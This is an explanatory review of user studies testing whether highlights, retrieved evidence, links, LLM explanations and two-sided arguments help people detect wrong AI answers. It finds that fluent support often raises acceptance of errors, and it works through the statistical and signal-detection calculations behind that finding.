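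Tagging also makes some models more accurate. Across 17 benchmarks, two models averaged 87.2% with tags and 85.4% without. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that tagging makes a model less likely to overlook a condition in the question. In one puzzle, someone has to find the one heavier coin among 12, but the question states that all the coins are identical. With ordinary chain of thought, a model started weighing coins, but with tags it answered that none was heavier. Reasoning models, which already work through a problem at length before answering, gained little or nothing, according to The Decoder's *Highlighted chain of thought prompting boosts LLM accuracy and verifiability*.

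The method only asks the model to tag important facts, so the tags don't necessarily show where an answer came from. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless write on the project's website that users can see "exactly where" the model "drew its answer from". They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each word as it processes a text, in two Llama 3.1 models. Key facts received 2.3% of the attention with tags and 2.8% without them, while the tags themselves received 4.5%. These results show that the tags affect how the models process the text, but not that the answers depend on the tagged words.

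### Why wrong answers can have convincing highlights

Nguyen and colleagues give several examples of wrong answers that users accepted:

- A passage describes three field goals that a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model tagged two of them and answered "two".
- Fog takes 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city 85 miles wide. The model worked out correctly that it had to multiply 241 by 17, but gave the result as 4,100 instead of 4,097.
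- Someone has 90 yuan towards a festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share but forgot to subtract it, so it answered 330 instead of 246.

Matching the colours would not reveal any of these errors. In the football example, a user who traces each highlight in the answer back to the passage finds both highlighted field goals there. A third field goal has no colour, so the user has to read the unmarked text to find it. In the other two examples, the model used the right facts and made its mistake afterwards.

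The model can change a fact while repeating the question. Llama 3.1 70B turned "231 women and children" into "201" and then calculated correctly with the wrong number. The highlight colours in the repeated question and the answer still matched, because the model wrote both. An interface that put the highlights on the user's original question would make this error easier to see.

The more often wrong answers come with convincing highlights, the less a convincing highlight should reassure a user. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its highlights look convincing on 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing highlight then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only 82%, which is hardly any reassurance, while an odd one lowers it to 67%, which is a useful warning. If a better method made the highlights on every answer convincing, they would no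 longer help users tell which answers were right.

### Checking answers with and without highlights

To test the effect on users, Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions from Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 models. Half were wrong. They also made a copy of each answer that was identical except for the highlights, which they removed. They randomly assigned 63 university students to see answers with or without highlights. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper or outside help.

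| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster and accepted more correct answers, but they missed 45% of the errors, compared with 28% for students without them.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. If the two groups were about the same size and the published spreads are standard deviations between students, the 17.4-point drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the 5.7-point gain on correct answers is slightly smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

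The time limit may also have contributed to the gain. When students ran out of time, the researchers recorded a rejection, taking the delay as a sign of low confidence. This rule probably affected the slower group more, making it look better on wrong answers and worse on correct ones. If students without highlights had run out of time on 7% of the correct answers, and students with highlights on none, that would account for the whole gain. For the time limit to explain the drop on wrong answers too, students without highlights would have had to run out of time on 38% of them, which is much less plausible.

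### When highlights raise overall accuracy

Half of the answers in the study were wrong, but most models do better than that in ordinary use. If q is the share of the model's answers that are correct, the share of right judgements is

without highlights: 78.82q + 72.21(1 − q)

with highlights: 84.48q + 54.83(1 − q).

Highlights therefore add 5.66 points for correct answers and take away 17.38 for wrong ones. They raise overall accuracy only if 5.66q is greater than 17.38(1 − q), which means that

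q > 17.38 / (5.66 + 17.38) ≈ 75%.

Nguyen and colleagues did a similar calculation with the real accuracy of five models on 17 benchmarks, and estimated that highlights would improve users' judgements by 3.3 points on average. The models did worse on SpartQA, a set of questions about the positions of objects, and there they estimated that highlights would worsen users' judgements by 2.2 points.

But if a model is this accurate, a user could do even better by not checking at all:

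| Model's accuracy | Checking without highlights | Checking with highlights | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50% |
| 70% | 76.8% | 75.6% | 70% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 95% |

Checking with highlights is the best of the three policies only when the model's accuracy is between about 75% and 78%. Above about 78%, people who checked the answers would reject so many correct ones that they would be right less often than if they had accepted every answer. People check the answers of a highly accurate model because its few errors could have serious consequences, but highlights made students miss such errors.

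The break-even point rises as accepting a wrong answer becomes worse relative to rejecting a correct one. If it is k times as bad, highlights are worthwhile only when q/(1 − q) is greater than about 3.07k. In the game with box-like objects, k was 4, so the model would have to be right at least 92% of the time. For k = 10, that figure rises to 97%.

These figures don't include the time saved. For 1,000 answers from a model that is 90% accurate, the study's averages imply that highlights would save about four hours of checking and lead users to accept 51 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. That could be worthwhile for someone sorting survey responses, but not for a pharmacist.

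They also leave out that tagging makes the model itself more accurate. To make up for users' lower vigilance, tagging would have to prevent about 38% of the model's errors. On the 17 benchmarks, it prevented only about an eighth of them. Even with that improvement, users would accept around 5.8 wrong answers per 100 with tags, compared with 4.1 without.

### Worse at detecting errors, or readier to accept?

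The students' results could mean that highlights made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones, or that they made students more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory can separate the two. Calculated from the group averages, discrimination (d′) fell from 1.39 to 1.14, and bias (c) fell from −0.11 to −0.45, where negative values mean a tendency to accept.

The shift in bias explains most of the pattern. If highlights had changed c by this amount and left d′ at 1.39, students would have accepted 87% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They actually accepted 84.5% and 45%.

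These values are only estimates, since each student judged about five answers of each kind and the students differed greatly from one another. Because the conversion from percentages to z-scores is not linear, d′ calculated from a group's average rates generally differs from the average d′ of its members. The drop in d′ is smaller than its likely standard error. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that highlights made students more willing to accept answers, but no clear evidence that highlights changed how well students could tell right answers from wrong ones.

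Accepting answers more readily is sometimes right. In this study, half of the answers were wrong and the scoring counted both kinds of error equally, so the best value of c was 0, and the group without highlights was closer to it. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the best value would be much lower, and both groups would have been too suspicious. Highlights are still a poor way to correct excess suspicion, because they look much the same whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. Telling users how accurate the model is would adjust their expectations more directly.

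### Highlights made by people and by algorithms

Better highlights might avoid these problems, and the obvious standard is what a person would highlight. Pafla and colleagues compared human and machine highlights on questions from SQuAD, where every answer is a phrase from a short passage. They first had 40 people answer questions and either highlight the words that supported their answer or explain it in writing. People highlighted about 15 words on average.

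The machine highlights came from two attribution methods applied to BERT. One was integrated gradients, which compares the real text with an empty baseline. For each number xᵢ in the model's representation of the text, the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where x′ is the baseline and f is the model's score for its answer. The integral averages the effect of a small change in xᵢ over all the steps from the baseline to the real text. All the scores together add up to the difference between f(x) and f(x′), so the method divides the whole change in the output among the words. The other method, conservative LRP, starts from the output and passes its score back through the layers of the model to the words. The researchers highlighted the 15 words with the highest scores, to match what people had done.

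A new group of 136 participants then judged whether answers were correct. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, with one type of highlight, one type of written explanation, or neither. All participants believed that an AI had produced the answers, highlights and explanations. In the group with human highlights, the wrong answers and their highlights came from people who had misunderstood the passage. The table shows the results for the highlights.

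| Highlights | Right judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| None | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Made by people | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| The answer only | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |

Participants rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients and judged answers faster with them, but made more mistakes. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the less helpful highlights made people read more carefully. This is possible, but each group had only about 15 people, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The experiment does show that ratings of helpfulness are a poor guide to whether highlights help people find errors.

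Across all the groups, including those with written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more tended to make more mistakes (a correlation of −0.38 between trust and accuracy). Trust may have made people careless, but accepting wrong answers may also have raised their trust. Participants rated their trust at the end and never learned which answers were right, so someone who had accepted most answers, including wrong ones, would naturally think the AI was good.

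Pafla and colleagues also describe explanation confirmation bias, in which people decide which words they would have highlighted, then judge the highlights by whether they match. The researchers noticed themselves doing this when testing the algorithms. It is a poor way to check an answer, because someone who has misread the passage will be reassured by highlights that reflect the same misreading. It may also be a misleading test of the algorithm, since an accurate picture of how a model works can look strange to a person.

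Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which good highlights helped people classify texts faster, but poor ones made them less accurate. Highlights on the wrong words draw attention away from the right ones, so making highlights less plausible is not a solution either.

### Experts and novices at Quizbowl

Users who know the subject may be better at ignoring misleading highlights. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) tested this in *What can AI do for me?* using Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word, starting with the hardest clues. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, and they win 10 points if they are right and lose 5 if they are wrong.

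Each player had a computer teammate that searched Wikipedia and old Quizbowl questions for the text most similar to the clues so far. The interface could show the computer's ten best guesses with their scores, an extract from the matching text, and highlights on the words that the question shared with that text. Because the computer worked by matching words, the highlights showed fairly directly how it had reached its guess, but they couldn't show whether the guess was right.

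The researchers randomly switched each kind of help on or off for every question, which gave eight combinations. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 crowdworkers, using a regression to separate the effect of the help from the effects of player skill and question difficulty.

Highlights improved the enthusiasts' accuracy more than any other single kind of help, while the extracts helped the crowdworkers most. In both groups, highlights led to the earliest answers. Crowdworkers waited much longer than enthusiasts to answer when they had no help, but with help they answered at about the same point as the enthusiasts and were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the crowdworkers trusted the computer too much, while the enthusiasts could ignore its bad suggestions.

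Some of this difference may have come from the set-up. The enthusiasts competed against each other, so they had a reason to answer early, while the crowdworkers played alone and could have waited for easier clues. But the crowdworkers also had a reason to finish quickly, and under the scoring rules a guess is better than no answer whenever its chance of being right is above one in three. Relying on the computer was also often sensible, because similar systems had beaten top human players.

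Experts can also reject good suggestions. One question mentioned a book with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a text saying that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three enthusiasts then gave a different answer, perhaps because of the word "not". The highlighted words matched the question, but the sentence around them was confusing.

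### Explanations for law school questions and reviews

In many studies of explanations, the AI is much more accurate than the people it is helping, so anything that makes people agree with it improves their results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight such studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI would have done better alone than with a person. They chose questions for their own experiments on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

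One task used 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. Highlights don't suit these questions well because they can't show a logical relationship such as a contradiction, so participants saw a written argument of one or two sentences instead. The researchers took the arguments for correct options from the book and wrote similar ones for the other options, so even the AI's wrong answers came with a carefully written argument.

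About 100 people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and about 100 others also saw the argument. Both groups did better than people working alone, but adding the argument made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.64). The argument tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when the AI was wrong.

In two other tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with highlights generated by LIME. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Again, highlights made them less accurate on the reviews the AI got wrong.

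Book reviews were an exception, where highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the AI's errors on this task were on reviews that people found easy. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the obvious mistakes and become more careful. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, the AI was more often right where people struggled, which made its help more valuable but also gave people more reason to defer to it.

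The researchers also replaced some of LIME's highlights with phrases one of them had chosen by hand. People liked these better but did not become significantly more accurate. As in the SQuAD experiment, more convincing highlights did not make errors easier to spot.

### Linking highlights to confidence

Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining highlights with estimates of uncertainty, independent checks and human review. One way to include uncertainty is to colour each part of an answer by how likely it is to be true, so that highlights look different on doubtful statements when the estimates are good.

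*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared designs of this kind in two experiments with 208 participants. People preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, an estimate of how likely it is to be accurate, and rated it easier to check than plain text. But these ratings don't measure how well people caught errors. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, highlights made checking faster, but people missed more errors. A better test would measure how often people accept true and false statements when the colours are right and when they are wrong.

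Bansal and colleagues did measure decisions, with a simpler method. When the AI's confidence was above its median, they highlighted only the words that supported its answer. When it was lower, they also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. Confidence was a useful signal on beer reviews, where seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the less confident half. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in that half. But they were not significantly more accurate overall than with only the answer and its confidence. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 less confident answers, so doubting it helped only if people could tell which seven were wrong.

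Colours also can't help users spot errors the model makes with confidence. RoBERTa's confidence scores were unreliable until the researchers adjusted them using other examples. Colours based on DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence wouldn't help with redefined words, and could do harm if users took a strong colour to mean that someone had checked the statement.

### When highlights save effort and when they persuade

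The strongest argument for highlights is that they help people find the relevant words quickly, which matters most in long texts. Pafla and colleagues used passages of at most 175 words, which people can read in under a minute, and they suggest that highlights may be more useful in longer ones. Someone with a 60-page contract can't read all of it for every question, so without highlights they might not check the answer at all. The experiments described here did not test this situation, so their results may underestimate the benefits of highlights.

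Highlights are most useful when the highlighted words are enough to answer the question. If a user asks when a contract ends and the end date is highlighted, they can usually check the answer by reading the sentence around it. But if they ask how many exceptions the contract contains, they can't tell from highlights on two of them that there is a third. Highlights are also a weak check on calculations, as the fog example shows, because the model may pick out the right numbers and then make a mistake.

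Users also need to be able to recognise a mistake. The results with book reviews and Quizbowl enthusiasts suggest that highlights do less harm, and may even help, when people can judge the answer for themselves. People who can't are more likely to treat the highlights as a reason to believe the answer. Time pressure probably makes this worse, because people can stop reading once they find a highlight that seems to fit. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, highlights on a positive opening sentence could lead people to overlook a review's negative ending.

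For these reasons, Pafla and colleagues recommend presenting highlights as a way to explore a text, not as explanations. A label such as "words the model tagged" would be more accurate, though people may still read the highlights as proof. Where mistakes have serious consequences, it would be safer to ask users to read the sentences around the highlights and look for anything unmarked that contradicts the answer. This uses up some of the time the highlights save, but it can help users find evidence the highlights missed, such as the third field goal.

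## Showing evidence, sources and opposing explanations

Highlights only mark words that the user can already see. If a system answers that 30 teams play in baseball's National League, colouring the number doesn't help a user who knows nothing about baseball. A sentence from an encyclopaedia might, because the user can compare it with the answer. Explanations had failed to help people in earlier experiments on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, where they could already read the whole review. González and colleagues suggest that evidence helped people in their experiment because it gave them new information.

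The evidence shown to users usually comes from the same search that produced the answer, so a bad search can both make the answer wrong and mislead the user.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

In 2020, González and colleagues hired seven groups of 75 online workers to judge answers from DPR, then one of the best systems for finding short answers in Wikipedia. Each worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong, and the first four did not count. Five groups heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and two read them on a screen.

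| What workers received | Right judgements |
|---|---|
| Spoken answer only | 57.2% |
| Spoken answer and confidence | 68.1% |
| The same, with a spoken passage | 70.4% |
| The same, with a spoken summary written by a person | 71.3% |
| The same, with a spoken sentence from the passage | 75.6% |
| Answer, confidence and sentence on screen | 74.7% |
| Answer, confidence and passage on screen | 77.6% |

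The researchers adjusted the confidence scores to match how often the system was right. Adding these scores alone accounted for about half of the 20-point difference in accuracy between the worst and best conditions. Adding a spoken sentence of evidence raised accuracy by another 7.5 points, which is the fairest measure of what evidence contributed. No group read the answer and confidence score on a screen without evidence, so the larger gain from showing a passage may come partly from reading instead of listening.

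Workers accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only the answer and the confidence score, 34% with a spoken sentence and 30% with a visible passage. Half of the answers were wrong, so the overall figures imply that workers accepted about 85% of correct answers with the visible passage and 76% with confidence alone. In signal detection terms, workers distinguished correct from wrong answers better with the passage (d′ of about 1.57, compared with 0.97 for confidence alone), while their overall tendency to accept answers hardly differed (c = −0.26 and −0.23). In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, highlights mainly made students more willing to accept answers.

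However, the set-up favoured showing evidence, because the researchers left out questions that the system answered correctly but with a passage that did not justify the answer. In ordinary use, such passages would lead people to reject some correct answers.

More evidence was not always better. The full passage took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and nearly 65% of listeners found it too long, although over 85% of those who read it thought its length was right. The written summary was as short as the single sentence but contained more facts, and it was not significantly better than the confidence score alone. Workers' own ratings would not have revealed these differences, because at least 80% called the response helpful in every condition except the answer-only one, where half did.

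### Why evidence for wrong answers convinces people

One of the researchers sorted the workers' mistakes by cause. In 60% to 65% of cases, the answer and its evidence were merely plausible. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and quoted a sentence that gave his birth name and religious order but didn't mention adoption.

Another 30% to 35% of mistakes, including the baseball answer, involved evidence that shared words with the question. The quoted sentence began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", but went on to include the American League and give the correct answer, 15 teams in each league.

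The remaining 3% to 5% came from people's prior beliefs. For example, when asked where in the body the longest bone is, the system answered "femur". People who knew that the femur is the longest bone may have accepted this answer without noticing that the question asked for a place.

The system's confidence in its answer about Saint Anthony was only 37%, well below the 50% break-even point for accepting an answer. Those who accepted it were shown this good warning but relied on an irrelevant sentence instead. Users might avoid some of these mistakes by checking whether the evidence answers the question, not just whether it mentions the answer.

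### When the evidence is incomplete

A passage can be enough for a system to find an answer but not enough for a user to check it. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question asking which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film. The model finds a passage about the film and answers "Alicia Vikander". Only users who know that Vikander is Swedish can tell this is wrong.

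The researchers asked 95 people to each judge ten answers that a version of BERT gave to HotpotQA questions, which require two Wikipedia passages to answer. Three of the ten answers were wrong. Everyone saw the passage that contained the correct answer. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the background passage needed to check the answer. A third group saw both passages with the crucial sentences highlighted. The last group saw an extra passage that was useful on some questions and related but useless on others.

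Without the background, people agreed with 89% of the correct answers and 61% of the wrong ones. With it, they agreed with 88% of the correct answers but only 47% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which could be due to chance, partly because so few answers were wrong.

Highlighting the crucial sentences made no difference. People with highlights still agreed with 46% of the wrong answers, even though the highlights were close to ideal, since people had identified those sentences when they created HotpotQA. In the study by González and colleagues, 40% of the useful comments from people who read the long passage suggested adding highlights to make the task easier and faster. Goyal and colleagues' result suggests that highlights would not have made them better at catching errors.

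Useless background did harm mainly by making people doubt correct answers. People who saw a mix of useful and useless background agreed with 93% of correct answers when the background was useful and 74% when it was not. For wrong answers, the rates were 53% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Goyal and colleagues also report that background raised people's confidence in their mistaken judgements from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale. But the p-value was 0.03, above the researchers' own threshold of 0.01, which was corrected for the number of tests, so the evidence for overconfidence is weaker than the paper suggests. There is clearer evidence that many people missed errors that the text they were shown could have revealed, since they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

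### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer, and many also provide links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details an explanation, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer. The researchers watched 16 people answer questions in June 2024 with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and participants accepted nine of these answers. Across both rounds, participants reached a correct answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked a source.

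A larger experiment, with 308 people, tested explanations and links separately. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw responses from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose text came from GPT-4o and whose links came from the search engine Perplexity. Half of its answers were wrong. Each participant saw every combination of correct or wrong answer, explanation or no explanation, and links or no links.

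| Response | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both correct and wrong answers, while links made them more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and links, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw the answer alone. Links had an encouraging but modest effect, raising the overall share of right answers from about 45% with the answer alone to 53%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

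The task was unusually hard because Kim and colleagues took the facts from children's books about surprising things and kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. That is why wrong answers without any support convinced more people than correct ones did.

Links can help only people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link still accepted most of its answers, but they got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when links were available but not opened. They also took about twice as long. Because participants chose whether to click, those who did may already have been more careful.

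Links can make an answer look better even to people who don't click them. In one experiment, adding links to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised ratings of how well it was justified from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4. These links were real and mostly led to accurate information. Chatbots sometimes give links that don't support what they wrote, and users who never open them would not find out.

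Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it listed, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. Participants still agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. Because so few explanations had this flaw and the researchers did not create it on purpose, other differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

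### A document, a few passages or an explanation

If people don't open links, a system can put the evidence beside the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to do this with 162 members of the public. Participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to write both correct answers and plausible wrong ones. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

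One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last had an explanation written by GPT-OSS-20B. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people had barely looked at this material, so the experiment shows the effect of the support when people use it.

Suppose people accept a share H of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones. Their acceptance rate is then 0.7H + 0.3F, and their accuracy is 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F). Solving these equations with the published averages gives the approximate values in the last two columns.

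| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read explanations were clearly worse at catching errors. Their overall accuracy did not reflect this because they accepted nearly all the correct answers. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

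By the estimates in the table, discrimination was similar in all three groups (d′ between 1.8 and 2.0), but explanations made people much more willing to accept answers (c = −1.16) than the full article (−0.35) or the paragraphs (−0.07) did. Highlights had a similar effect in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

The participants' instructions probably made the problem worse. The prompt told GPT-OSS-20B to justify the answer, but participants read that a different AI would check it and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent opinion. An explanation that assessed the answer instead of defending it might have helped more. The model sometimes departed from the prompt and explained why an answer was wrong. Without these cases, people would probably have caught even fewer errors.

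The form of support made no clear difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as a location. But for lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, and those with three paragraphs fell in between. A few paragraphs may leave out some of what a summary needs to cover.

### Arguments for and against a claim

An LLM can argue both sides of a claim and let the user decide, instead of giving a one-sided explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on claims from a game in which people try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged whether 20 claims were true, and half were. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations with access to ten Wikipedia passages, and it classified 78% of the claims correctly.

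The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether GPT-3.5's one-sided explanation reached the correct verdict.

| What people saw with the claim | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| One-sided explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

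When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw its one-sided explanation did worse than people who had no help. Showing arguments for both sides raised accuracy in these cases from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when GPT-3.5 was right. With a gain of 21 points and a loss of 14, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if GPT-3.5 is right less than 60% of the time, and it was already more accurate than that. Two-sided arguments would make more sense where one kind of error, accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, is much worse than the other and the user has time to look further.

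It is also unclear how much of the change came from the opposing argument. The one-sided explanation included GPT-3.5's verdict, but people who saw both arguments were not told which side GPT-3.5 favoured. Hiding the verdict could by itself have made them less likely to follow it. Separating the two effects would have required another group that saw both arguments and the verdict.

According to participants' comments, they based 42% of their judgements with two-sided arguments on which side was more convincing. Judging this way works badly when the model invents a fact to support a side. For example, one argument repeated the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, while the opposing argument gave his true rank, fifth. Nothing in the two texts showed which was right. In another 27% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer, and participants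 accepted it. GPT-3.5 sometimes could not argue for a false claim even when told to. A more capable model might be better at arguing for either side, and people would then lose the clue that agreement between the arguments provides.

People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the ten passages and one minute with the one-sided explanation, but their overall accuracy was similar (73% and 74%). People with passages caught more of GPT-3.5's mistakes but agreed with fewer of its correct verdicts. Showing both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes and was not significantly better than showing passages alone. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of claims. When evidence was missing, both GPT-3.5 and the people who relied on the passages made more mistakes.

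Showing alternative answers does not reliably prevent over-reliance either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers to questions where it had low confidence. This helped when the model's answer was correct but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. The imbalance did not appear when people instead worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

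### Several answers that disagree

LLMs can give different answers to the same question, but most interfaces show only one. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. GPT-3.5 had written some passages in favour of the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others in favour of Germany. Participants guessed the answer before reading and took a three-question test on the facts afterwards.

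People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI's abilities than people whose passages agreed, but the two groups' average test scores were about the same. After the researchers accounted for how many passages were correct and which came first, disagreement was associated with better scores when people saw two passages, but not when they saw three. Some participants wrote that the conflict had made them read more carefully, while others counted how many passages gave each answer. One was confident that the answer was Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

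How often people changed their minds is a better indicator of reliance. Of the 57 people whose first guess differed from a single passage or from several that all agreed, 54 switched to the AI's answer. When three passages disagreed, people switched to the majority answer less often, but about equally often whether that answer was correct (27 of 38) or wrong (11 of 16). Disagreement made them more cautious but no better at recognising when to trust the majority. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so the results could differ in other settings.

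The method also depends on the model giving different answers when it is wrong. In Wu and Xiao's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash often gave the same wrong answer every time. A user who compared those answers would have found no conflict and might have become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Explaining the user's likely mistake

An explanation can also compare the AI's suggestion with what the user would probably have chosen. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 628 people chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of cases. A model of typical human choices predicted the likely mistake, and GPT-4 explained why the AI's suggestion was better.

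These explanations helped people learn. In a later test without AI, people who had seen them chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations. But both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the comparison was also wrong, and usually worse, so the contrast made a bad suggestion look good. A system that doesn't know it is wrong can easily do the same with real questions. (Contrasting pairs used for teaching avoid this because the teacher already knows which answers are correct.)

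### Do explanations help only when they make checking easier?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the system's answer. In their example, it can take a long time to find out whether there is a way through a maze, but if the system draws a path, anyone can follow it to check. The path is useful even if the system found its answer in some other way. By contrast, a faithful account of how the system reached its answer may not help people check it.

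They reviewed 29 results from earlier studies to support this theory. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes it easier for a theory to fit. One of their five successes is the experiment by González and colleagues, where it is not clear that the human-AI team beat the AI alone. Workers could only accept or reject an answer, and none answered the questions without the AI. With the visible passage, they accepted about 85% of the correct answers, so they ended up with a correct answer to about 43% of the questions. Accepting everything would have raised that to 50%, but would also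 have left them with more wrong answers.

The results on wrong answers mostly support the theory. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given Wikipedia passages, working links or background information that had been missing. They accepted more when they were given a fluent explanation and nothing independent to compare it with. Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception, but they still fit the theory because readers could find the error in the text itself.

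Other results show that being able to check an answer is not enough. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, and participants in Goyal and colleagues' study accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even with the decisive passage on the screen. Highlighting the right sentences did not help, although it should have made checking easier still. Fok and Weld partly allow for this by noting that people differ in how willing they are to think hard about an explanation.

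Evidence can also confirm answers better than it refutes them. Fok and Weld point out that a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. Similarly, a passage that fails to support an answer doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. This may be why people rejected correct answers more often when Goyal and colleagues gave them useless background, and when Irons and colleagues gave them three paragraphs instead of the whole article.

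Accepting an answer may be sensible even when people can't check it. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by whether the answer turned out to be right and judging it by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right. The model in Goyal and colleagues' study was right 70% of the time, so participants who accepted an answer they couldn't check would usually get a correct one. Most experiments would still count every wrong answer they accepted as over-reliance. Background gave participants a better basis for deciding whether to accept an answer.

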